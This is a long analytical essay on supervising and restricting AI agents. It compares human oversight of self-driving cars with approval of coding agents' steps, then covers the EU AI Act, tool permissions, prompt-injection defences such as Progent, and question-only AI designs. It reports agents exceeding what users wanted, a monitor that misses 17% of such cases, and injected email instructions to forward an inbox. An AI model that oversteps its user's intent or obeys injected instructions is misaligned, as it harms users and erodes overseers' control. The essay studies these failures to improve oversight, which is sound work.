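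Another supportable claim is that an agent's results vary by no more than a stated amount. Testers can repeat a task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory to measure the normal variation, then look for later changes that exceed it. Suppose that an agent produces an acceptable plan in 70 of 100 runs before deployment and in 55 of 100 a month later. The standard error of the difference is

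√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.068

The drop of 0.15 is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the testers had done only 20 runs each time, the same drop would have been about one standard error, and they couldn't have distinguished it from ordinary variation. This is a practical problem for research on groups of agents. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

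Finally, test results could expire after a set time or after a specified change, such as a new tool, a new ally or a measured shift in behaviour. To detect a shift in behaviour, testers could keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed the tests, regularly give it a sample of the deployed agent's recent inputs, and compare what the two do. The copy has to stay fixed because a slow decline could go unnoticed if testers kept updating the baseline. Medical device regulators already let manufacturers agree on a range of permitted changes in advance, and a military could do the same for updates to an agent.

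Under this system, the decision to use an agent is never final. Richard and colleagues say that somebody has to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, but they don't know how large a change should require retesting or withdrawing the agent. A strict threshold could force staff to stop using a planning agent in the middle of a campaign, when they may have no time to retest it and may have forgotten how to plan without it.

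## Human supervision of vehicles and of agents

Richard and colleagues mostly left open whether a human operator can step in before a system does harm. People already supervise cars and software agents, and their record gives some idea of the answer. A driver may watch over a car that steers and brakes by itself, a remote assistant may respond to requests from a driverless robotaxi, and a programmer or office worker may approve an agent's steps one at a time.

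| | Driver watching an assisted car | Remote assistant for a robotaxi | Person approving an agent's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Whether to brake or steer | Whether a signal is active, or which way to go round an obstacle | Whether to allow a command, an edit, a message or a payment |
| Time available | Often a second or two, without warning | Usually seconds, while the car drives on or waits | As long as the person likes, while the agent sits idle |
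| Knowledge needed | How to drive | Traffic rules and what the cameras show | The task, the software, and what else the step could affect |
| Can the act be undone? | Not after a collision | Only until the car acts on the advice | An edit usually can, a sent email can't |
| Safe fallback | Braking, if the driver does it in time | The car stays put or pulls over | Refusing the step, which may leave work half finished |

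The driver has the narrowest of these jobs. Everyone with a licence knows how to do it, and braking is nearly always a reasonable response. If having a narrow job made supervision easy, drivers should be very good at supervising.

### Watching a car that hardly ever fails

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

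The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

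The employee had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash.

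Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including noticing when the automation fails. But even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, and they tend to need those skills at the most difficult moments.

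*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later experiments and found that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. It also found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. In some of the experiments, people missed more failures when a system was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

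Improving a car's software can make its driver a worse supervisor. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the driver reacts in time on 90% of those occasions. That leaves one unhandled failure every 10,000 miles. If an update makes failures ten times rarer but the bored driver now catches only half of them, there is one unhandled failure every 20,000 miles, so the tenfold improvement in the software has only halved the rate of unhandled failures.

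### Answering a robotaxi's questions

Remote assistance avoids most of this problem because the car asks for help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a lorry should be safe even if nobody answers, because it can pull off the road. Waymo gave Markey a similar account in its letter. Its assistants wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars, and each answers one request, usually within seconds, before returning to the pool. Some requests only concern whether a car is clean or empty, while others ask for a path round an obstacle. The car can reject the advice.

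Waymo tests assistants on each type of request before letting them handle it, and recertifies them every six months. An assistant who feels tired can log out, and the software passes the work to somebody else, but the driver of an assisted car can't hand over the driving like this on a freeway.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus because it received the wrong answer to a very narrow question. According to the NTSB, the car had sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", which needed only a one-word answer. The car was stationary, so it could safely have kept waiting.

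All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reasonably says that the incident casts doubt on this. It also raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or was looking at out-of-date pictures, since about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. But the NTSB says this assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so a distant call centre doesn't explain the mistake. A car that asks for help because it is unsure is also poorly equipped to recognise a wrong answer.

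A car can ask for help only if its software detects that it needs help. Uber's software failed to detect this in 2018, and Waymo's failed in the autumn of 2025, when a fault in its priorities made cars drive past school buses.

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can take control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, which Tesla describes as a last resort. Playtech.ro's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* (2026) reports five crashes that happened while a remote employee was in control. The cars hit a metal fence, a construction barrier, a parked SUV, a rubbish container and a tree stump. Nobody was hurt, and the cars that hit the SUV and the container were moving at about walking pace or slower. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

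Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car covers about four and a half feet in that time.

### Staff per car and requests per mile

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Human Progress (2026) reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai had one assistant for every 20 cars in early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30, and that Chinese regulators had long required about one for every three. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes a bill that would require at least one for every five passenger cars. Waymo would need 600 people on duty to cover its fleet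 at that ratio.

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars receive help. Waymo called the number a trade secret, and May Mobility said such figures could mislead because companies measure them differently. Waymo did say its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

With these staffing figures, assistants can attend to cars for at most about 7% of total driving time, if each assistant handles one car at a time. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, which takes 160,000 hours at 25 mph. Human Progress concludes from the staffing ratio that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, which is right if situations are measured by driving time.

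The ratio doesn't show that help is rare. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the same staff could give 1.4 million answers a week, or one every three miles. At 400,000 rides a week, that would be more than three per ride. The true number is probably far lower, since assistants also need spare capacity for busy periods, but we can't tell from the ratio how much lower.

Older evidence on how often operators intervene doesn't help much. In its letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, but the two figures may count different things.

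Average staffing is also a poor guide to whether staff can keep up when many cars need help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why the company's cars added to San Francisco's traffic jams during the December blackout. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars.

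If 70 assistants take 30 seconds per answer, they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last car waits about seven minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. That would help on an ordinary busy evening, but in a blackout the cars are already on the street when the requests start.

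### Approving an agent's steps

Software agents also ask for help, by requesting permission. A robotaxi sends a request when it detects an ambiguous situation, but many coding agents send one for any step in a category the user hasn't approved beforehand, so the user sees many harmless requests.

If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read and answer, the user spends 100 minutes a day on requests. Thirty seconds is plenty for a request to list the files in a folder, but it wouldn't have been enough in the Replit case, where a careful customer would have had to find out which database the tests used. If ten of the 200 requests take ten minutes each, the total rises to three and a quarter hours. If the user spends only five seconds on each request, the total falls to 17 minutes, but the user properly checks hardly any of them.

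In a 2026 article about an automatic approval feature, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. This figure doesn't by itself show that users are rubber-stamping requests, though people often take it as a sign of that. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if the other 7% were bad.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, gives a better picture of how supervision changes as users gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. They may also give the agent harder tasks,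 which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

None of these figures measures how many bad steps people let through, because that requires knowing which steps were bad. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If permission requests worked the same way and 1% of the 200 daily requests were harmful, the user would approve about three harmful steps in a five-day week. Reading commands is a different task from searching images, so this estimate only indicates how rarity could affect approvals.

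Expertise gives limited protection against wrong automated suggestions. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. They could presumably have classified many of those scans correctly without a suggestion. A person approving an agent's step is in much the same position, because the agent has already proposed an answer.

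### The case that agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems get worse the longer people work with agents. Their argument, published in August, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can list everything an agent might do, so testing before release isn't enough and a person has to judge its actions while it runs.
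2. That person has to follow the agent's reasoning, its plan, the tools it uses and what it has already done, all of which appear faster than anyone can read them.
3. The constant requests cause "approval fatigue", and people stop paying attention to what they approve.
4. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and become worse at spotting mistakes.
5. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, they reward plans that tired people accept easily.

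They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Bainbridge and decades of automation research support the claims about attention and lost practice. For AI, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' accounts of their own boredom and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither measures how well people catch an agent's errors. Mitchell and colleagues also call the training loop "potential" and don't show that it has happened. Users who approve an agent's steps may still write some code themselves, and nobody knows how much practice is enough to maintain their skills.

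Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that people only have to evaluate the results a search engine gives them, whereas they are supposed to authorise an agent's actions while it carries out a long plan. This distinction is fair, but it also suggests a remedy, to stop asking people to authorise every action.

### Supervising plans, exceptions and results

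Supporters of more autonomous agents think people can supervise software as a manager supervises an employee, with other AI systems doing much of the checking. The manager agrees on a plan, asks to hear about anything unusual and looks at the result, but doesn't approve each email the employee sends. In the earlier example, the user might read one plan in the morning, ten unusual requests during the day and one set of changes in the evening. At ten minutes each, these would take two hours, which is longer than 200 quick approvals but leaves time to think about each decision.

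Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend limits on what an agent may do without permission, automated checks on anything that doesn't require judgement, and "batch review", in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. They also mention "guardian agents" that would warn people when their oversight was getting worse. They disagree mainly with the idea that better tools are enough.

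Reviewing an agent's plan can miss problems because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Reviewing results can reveal a problem too late. In the earlier choir example, the treasurer might learn only in the evening that her concert had lost its hall. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of every change, may be easier to verify than a more capable model that operates somebody's account by clicking. Reviewing results therefore suits programming better than errands.

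Exceptions depend on something noticing that a step is unusual. In Claude Code, a second model can check the agent's actions in place of the user. In its article on automatic approval, Anthropic reported that this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. At 200 actions a day, that is about one false alarm a day, too few to tire a user. The miss rate is less reassuring, and because it comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

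AI reviewers can nevertheless do better than people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did this less often than the model alone. This supports giving reviewers AI help, at least for code. It is less clear what happens after six months, when reviewers may have grown complacent about the helper too.

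Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate probably lies between 39% and 78%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is more useful to an organisation than the number of requests its staff approve. They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from the agent's work. A Waymo assistant has no stake in whether a passenger arrives on time, whereas a programmer approving an agent's commands usually wants the job finished.

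### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 says that providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
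- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The organisation using the system has to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply directly to most road vehicles, which the EU regulates through type approval.

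This is a sensible list, and it mentions overreliance, which few laws do. But being aware of complacency doesn't prevent it, according to the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision. A stop button is useful only to someone who has noticed a problem, and Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

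Whether Article 14 applies depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component of certain regulated products or in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. This test works well for software that marks exams, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that it fits agents badly because an agent built for general use has no single purpose for the provider to describe, and its users may decide its purpose long after they buy it.

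A school might buy an agent to arrange meetings and order paper, then later ask it to rank the children applying for places. The new task falls under access to education, one of the eight areas, even though the agent's model and tools have not changed. Whoever designed its oversight would have had the original office tasks in mind.

The European Commission addressed part of this problem in draft guidelines in May 2026. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Providers of broad agents must therefore either accept high-risk duties and design oversight for uses they can't foresee, or convincingly rule out those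 uses.

If the school's supplier had ruled out admissions work, the school could legally become the provider because it changed the system's purpose. The original supplier would normally have to help with technical documents and a list of known failures. Under the amended Act, however, the supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. The school could then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out.

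The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in June to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

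## Restricting an agent's tools and tasks

A provider that can't foresee what people will ask of its agent can still restrict what the agent is able to do. Limiting its permissions shrinks its action space. Dividing its work among specialised services shrinks the goal set of each service, and limiting how many steps it takes on its own shortens its trajectories. The most drastic restriction is to build a system that only answers questions, with no goals of its own and no way to act directly. (An operational design domain, like a robotaxi's, restricts the environment instead.)

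### Three versions of an email assistant

Suppose an accountant has an assistant that reads her email and writes replies. One version can only save drafts for her to send. Another can also send messages, but only to the 200 people in her address book. A third has a browser with access to all her accounts.

| Version | What it can change | What a tester can check completely | What a tester can only sample |
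|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Her drafts folder | That nothing leaves without her | Whether the drafts are right, and whether she notices when they aren't |
| Known contacts | What 200 people receive in her name | That the software refuses every other address | Whether each message suits its recipient |
| Browser | Anything she could change on any website | Very little | Whole errands, on sites that change without notice |

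The drafting version can misstate a tax deadline, and its user may send the draft after a quick glance, so the tester has to study how she checks drafts as well as how the software writes them.

With 200 contacts there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible groups of recipients. The tester doesn't need to try them all, because ordinary code can check each address separately, but still has to find out how people get into the address book. If the email program adds everyone the user replies to, one reply is enough to add a stranger. The contents of the messages matter too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an email to a colleague can do harm if it asks the colleague to ignore a security alert.

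Giving the agent a browser, which is a general-purpose tool, removes the limits set by the short list. The agent can now open her webmail and write to anyone, not only the people in her address book. It can also file a tax return.

### Checking every tool call

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. This is difficult for an agent because its job keeps changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store code. One common kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can open. Summarising the open issues in one project requires two read-only tools, but the user's next request may be to fix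 a program, which requires permission to write.

A developer can also restrict how an agent uses a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels of restriction, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, and what inputs the agent may give the tool, such as a recipient or an amount.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a design that works at this level of detail. A language model writes a policy for each task, listing the tools the agent may call and the inputs it may give them. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that somebody has emailed to him:

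1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of his recent emails on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes to allow reading emails, looking up his Slack details and posting there. Because this expands the policy, it needs approval.
3. The agent finds his Slack name, and the new policy allows messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
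4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward his inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so the software blocks the call.

A solver (a program that settles logical questions by proof) checks whether each change expands what the policy allows. So the agent's action space can only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion, even if an outsider has misled the model that writes the policies.

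Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which outsiders try to misdirect an agent. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers set the software to approve every expansion. They report that the agents remained successful at ordinary tasks. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, did worse on both measures. It could only let an agent write to everybody or to nobody.

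When a person reviewed every policy expansion, no attempts succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so an agent whose policy changed 200 times a day would need 12 approvals. That is much better than asking about every step, although a reviewer in an experiment may be more alert than an office worker.

Removing unneeded permissions may not make an agent less successful if its job is always the same. *PRISM* (2026) describes an assistant with 47 tools that finds failed software releases in the logs and reports them. Researchers took away tools and measured how often it still succeeded. Success fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating reports. Removing the terminal, file deletion or email made no clear difference. The assistant had used the terminal in 31% of its normal runs, so a developer who kept every frequently used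 tool would have kept the terminal, a powerful tool the assistant didn't need.

These methods limit which calls an agent can make, but a permitted call can still be a mistake, such as running the tests in the reconstructed Replit incident. Rules about tools also work poorly when the tool is a mouse pointer, because a click can press any button. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes this point about agents that use browsers, computers and phones, and *Progent* doesn't cover agents that click on screens.

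### What a fixed menu costs

A stricter design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the password settings. The model turns her request into one of these actions and never sees the result, so text hidden in the shop's data can't influence it.

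For an assistant that organises files, the researchers acknowledge that the menu moves most of the work to whoever writes the commands and loses most of the model's ability to handle vague requests. For example, a request to collect "all tax-related PDFs" needs something that can read the files and judge which ones qualify.

A looser design lets the model choose its actions for each task, but only before it reads any outside data. If a user asks the model to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A misleading calendar entry could still change the email's text but not its recipient. This design works badly when each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in the choir's errand.

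Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, measured how much an agent can lose. They gave agents 729 office tasks on three business platforms. Some agents had a catalogue of ready-made tools for the platform, some had a browser, and some had a terminal for writing and running their own code. These are the results with GPT-5.4, and the other three models gave a similar picture:

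| Platform | Tools in catalogue | Completed with catalogue | With browser | With terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 18.5% | 69.4% | 77.0% |
| GitLab | 81 | 47.9% | 81.4% | 71.3% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| All tasks | – | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |

The smallest catalogue did best because its seven tools could create, read, change or delete almost any kind of record. The 83 ServiceNow tools were narrow, and many tasks needed something none of them could do. A restricted agent doesn't necessarily stop when it gets stuck. One agent that had to order an iPad found the product but had no tool for ordering, so it opened a support ticket instead.

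Bechard and colleagues then gave agents a single tool that could send any request to the platform, which closed nearly the whole gap. So the gap was mostly due to the narrow range of actions the agents could take before.

This comparison probably overstates how much a careful restriction would hurt performance. The researchers used popular existing catalogues that nobody had designed for the test tasks or for safety. Someone who knew the tasks could have added an ordering tool. But part of the gap remained on tasks that the catalogues covered, because their tools couldn't fill in every field or search in every way. The tests also checked mainly whether the agent had done what the user asked, so they don't show how many unwanted actions a restricted catalogue would prevent.

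### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that society could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services that each do a particular kind of task. His best example is translation. A superb translator might need to know psychology, chemistry and history, but its task ends when it has turned one text into another. Its goal set is small despite its broad knowledge, and nothing in the task rewards it for acquiring money or making plans for next year.

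He also separates building a service from using it. A development system can work for months on a translator, and customers then receive a stable product that testers have already examined. The naval agent's memory kept changing, so it had no stable version to examine.

Together, however, Drexler's services are meant to cover nearly every task, including developing new services, and he expects some services to coordinate others. Suppose a customer asks a coordinator to arrange a conference, and it can call on services for booking, payment, translation and email. The coordinator has to form subgoals and choose among actions, much as a general agent does. Testing 20 services separately takes 20 sets of tests, but there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five calls.

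Permissions combine in the same way. If one agent can read salary records and another can post on the company's website, together they can publish the salaries, though neither could do it alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes checking at the design stage how permissions held by different agents across an organisation could combine.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest putting a rising price on such combinations. They start from a rule that a single session must never combine three things: input from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send information out. If a session has a share φ of the forbidden combination, they multiply the cost of further permissions by

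s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three permissions and 3 for an agent with two, and the software refuses to grant the third. Giving up a permission doesn't lower the multiplier, because the model may still remember what it read. Smaller agents that it starts inherit its history, so dividing up the work doesn't get around the rule. The accountant's assistant already reads strangers' emails and her private ones, so under this rule it could draft replies (if saving a draft doesn't count as a change) but not send them, even to her contacts. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the scheme, and they admit that it can't track information passed to an unrelated agent.

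Drexler acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need more study. One advantage of his design over a single general agent is that developers control which services can communicate, so they can inspect or block what passes between them. This may be harder if every service runs on a general language model, as AI Dungeon does.

### A limit on consecutive actions

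Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene, to prevent catastrophes, including human extinction. He assumes that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A short sequence of the remaining actions should be fairly safe too, but nobody can be sure that a carefully planned sequence of thousands is safe.

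An agent's actions are much easier to observe than the state of the world, because the developer has defined them and the agent's own software can count them. In simple simulated worlds, researchers do monitor the state and stop an agent when it becomes dangerous. Osogami objects that nobody can observe the whole state of the real world, or say which features of it would warn of a catastrophe nobody has seen before.

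This means ignoring where the agent started, so a sequence has to be acceptable from any ordinary starting point. Osogami defends this partly by noting that in some systems the starting state matters less as time passes. He concedes that the real world rarely works like this, since changes such as deleting a database can be permanent.

A regulator could raise the limit gradually, allowing sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very little risk. There are usually far too many sequences to test them all, so the evidence has to come from a sample. A sample of ordinary runs is weak evidence about the sequences Osogami fears most, which an agent would choose because they are unusually effective.

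The count also depends on how you define an action. Osogami would let developers leave out internal reasoning and count only steps that affect something outside the agent. But a single terminal command can run a program that sends a thousand emails. He replies that an agent isn't fit for release if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to make sure the individual actions are safe. This position is consistent, but it would rule out most agents that have a terminal or a browser.

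Several agents can also jointly exceed a limit that each one stays within. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board in July 2026 had been limited to ten actions, they could still have taken 12,000 in total. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents jointly, but he has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance.

Even so, a limit like this is simple to enforce, and it gives a person a chance to notice that something has gone wrong. With a limit of ten steps, an agent on a 40-step errand would pause three times before finishing. Those pauses help only if the person examines what the agent has done, and the choir could have lost its booking before the first pause.

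### Systems that only answer questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose removing the goals as well as the actions. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would represent their uncertainty. If somebody asked whether a drug damages the liver, the system would give a probability, and it would have no goal that depended on what the person did next. The proposal is attractive because a system with no goals in the world has no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

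Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system to guard agents that other people build. It would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. The small risks from the actions it allows would still add up over a long task.

Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* traces a similar, older idea to a 2012 post by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky described a "tool AI" that works out which action would best achieve some result and displays its reasoning, as Google Maps displays a route. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. But this last step is easy to add, as developers found when they turned language models into agents.

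Advice can also affect the world when no software carries it out. Osogami mentions a legal team that submitted a court filing citing nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT, and a professor who insisted on failing students after ChatGPT's output falsely stated that it had written their papers. Testers of an adviser therefore have to find out how people use its answers, particularly answers they can't easily check.

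Drexler's partial reply is that a developer can train a system to give good advice without training it to get people to accept that advice, which should remove one reason for it to manipulate them. That seems right, but it doesn't protect people who trust advice that is wrong but not manipulative. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

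### Why users want broader agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that restrictions of this kind tend not to last. A person who has to read and carry out every recommendation is slow, so a business that lets its AI act will usually beat one that doesn't. He adds that acting makes a system better at thinking, because choices about what to read, what to calculate and which experiment to run are all actions.

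Bechard and colleagues' results support the commercial part of this argument. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent completed nearly twice as many tasks as the agent with the catalogue, and it cost slightly less per task ($0.19 against $0.23). Downloads of general-purpose tools have also been growing. But demand for breadth varies. A shop that wants a chatbot to handle returns gains little from letting it do anything else, and may be embarrassed if someone shares a screenshot of it insulting the shop's products.

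In a post from early 2025, Mateusz defends "bounded AI", which would act on its own and could be extremely capable, but only in one domain. Developers would make it good at what its job requires and keep it bad at whatever would make it dangerous. A laboratory assistant, for instance, could search for new drugs and test them on cells or miniature organs, after someone independent had checked each experiment. It would be poor at persuading people and unable to copy itself to another computer. Users would still get much of the benefit of an agent, so they would have less reason to bypass the limits.

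One commenter asked how this differed from corrigibility, the aim of building AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Mateusz answered that bounded systems would be too weak to need full corrigibility. The commenter also doubted that a useful bounded system would stop other people from building something more powerful. Mateusz replied that how people judge the risks and benefits depends partly on what kinds of AI are already available, and that it might be possible, though not easy, to influence this.

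Developers also may not be able to separate the abilities they want from the ones they fear. Mateusz pointed to the uneven abilities of models at the time, such as one that could answer doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Those gaps were accidental, and he acknowledged that they might not last. In his own example, a programming agent would be unable to insert security holes on purpose, but a programmer who knows how to remove such holes generally knows how to make them.

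The laboratory assistant looks more promising. Mateusz suggests that a model for drug research could learn without material on politics or society, which would restrict the model itself rather than just its tools. Drexler's translator gives reason to expect that even this restriction would make the model perform worse, because broad knowledge may help a system do a single narrow task.

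## Predicting an agent from its goals

Even when a system needs broad knowledge and general tools to be useful, its supervisors can try to predict it from its goals. People predict each other this way. An office manager can do many things and has dozens of goals, but her colleagues usually know where she will be at nine on Monday. If this method also works for AI agents, a broad planner with clear goals might be easier to predict than a narrow system with obscure goals. In that case, the size of the action space would matter much less than it seems to.

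### Treating a system as a rational agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks it into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its purpose and what it has been in a position to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

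He contrasts this with two other methods. One is to work from the laws of physics, and the other is to assume that a thing will do what its designer meant it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Neither helps much with a language model that has a browser, because the calculations are too large to follow and nobody designed most of its behaviour in detail.

The intentional stance usually narrows the range of actions an agent might take, but not to a single action. A chess player may have dozens of legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen have any merit. Nobody can predict a stock trader's exact orders, but someone who knows the trader may be sure that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

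Dennett considers this vagueness a strength. In his example, a man telephones his wife to say he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and she tells him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics would have to calculate every turn and near miss along the way to predict the same thing.

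People can also easily invent a goal after the event, so explaining an action by a goal is useful only if the goal would have helped someone predict the action. Dennett points out that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Reports of AI incidents can have the same weakness. Once an agent has cancelled a choir's concert, anyone can name a goal that explains the cancellation, even if that goal would not have helped anyone predict it.

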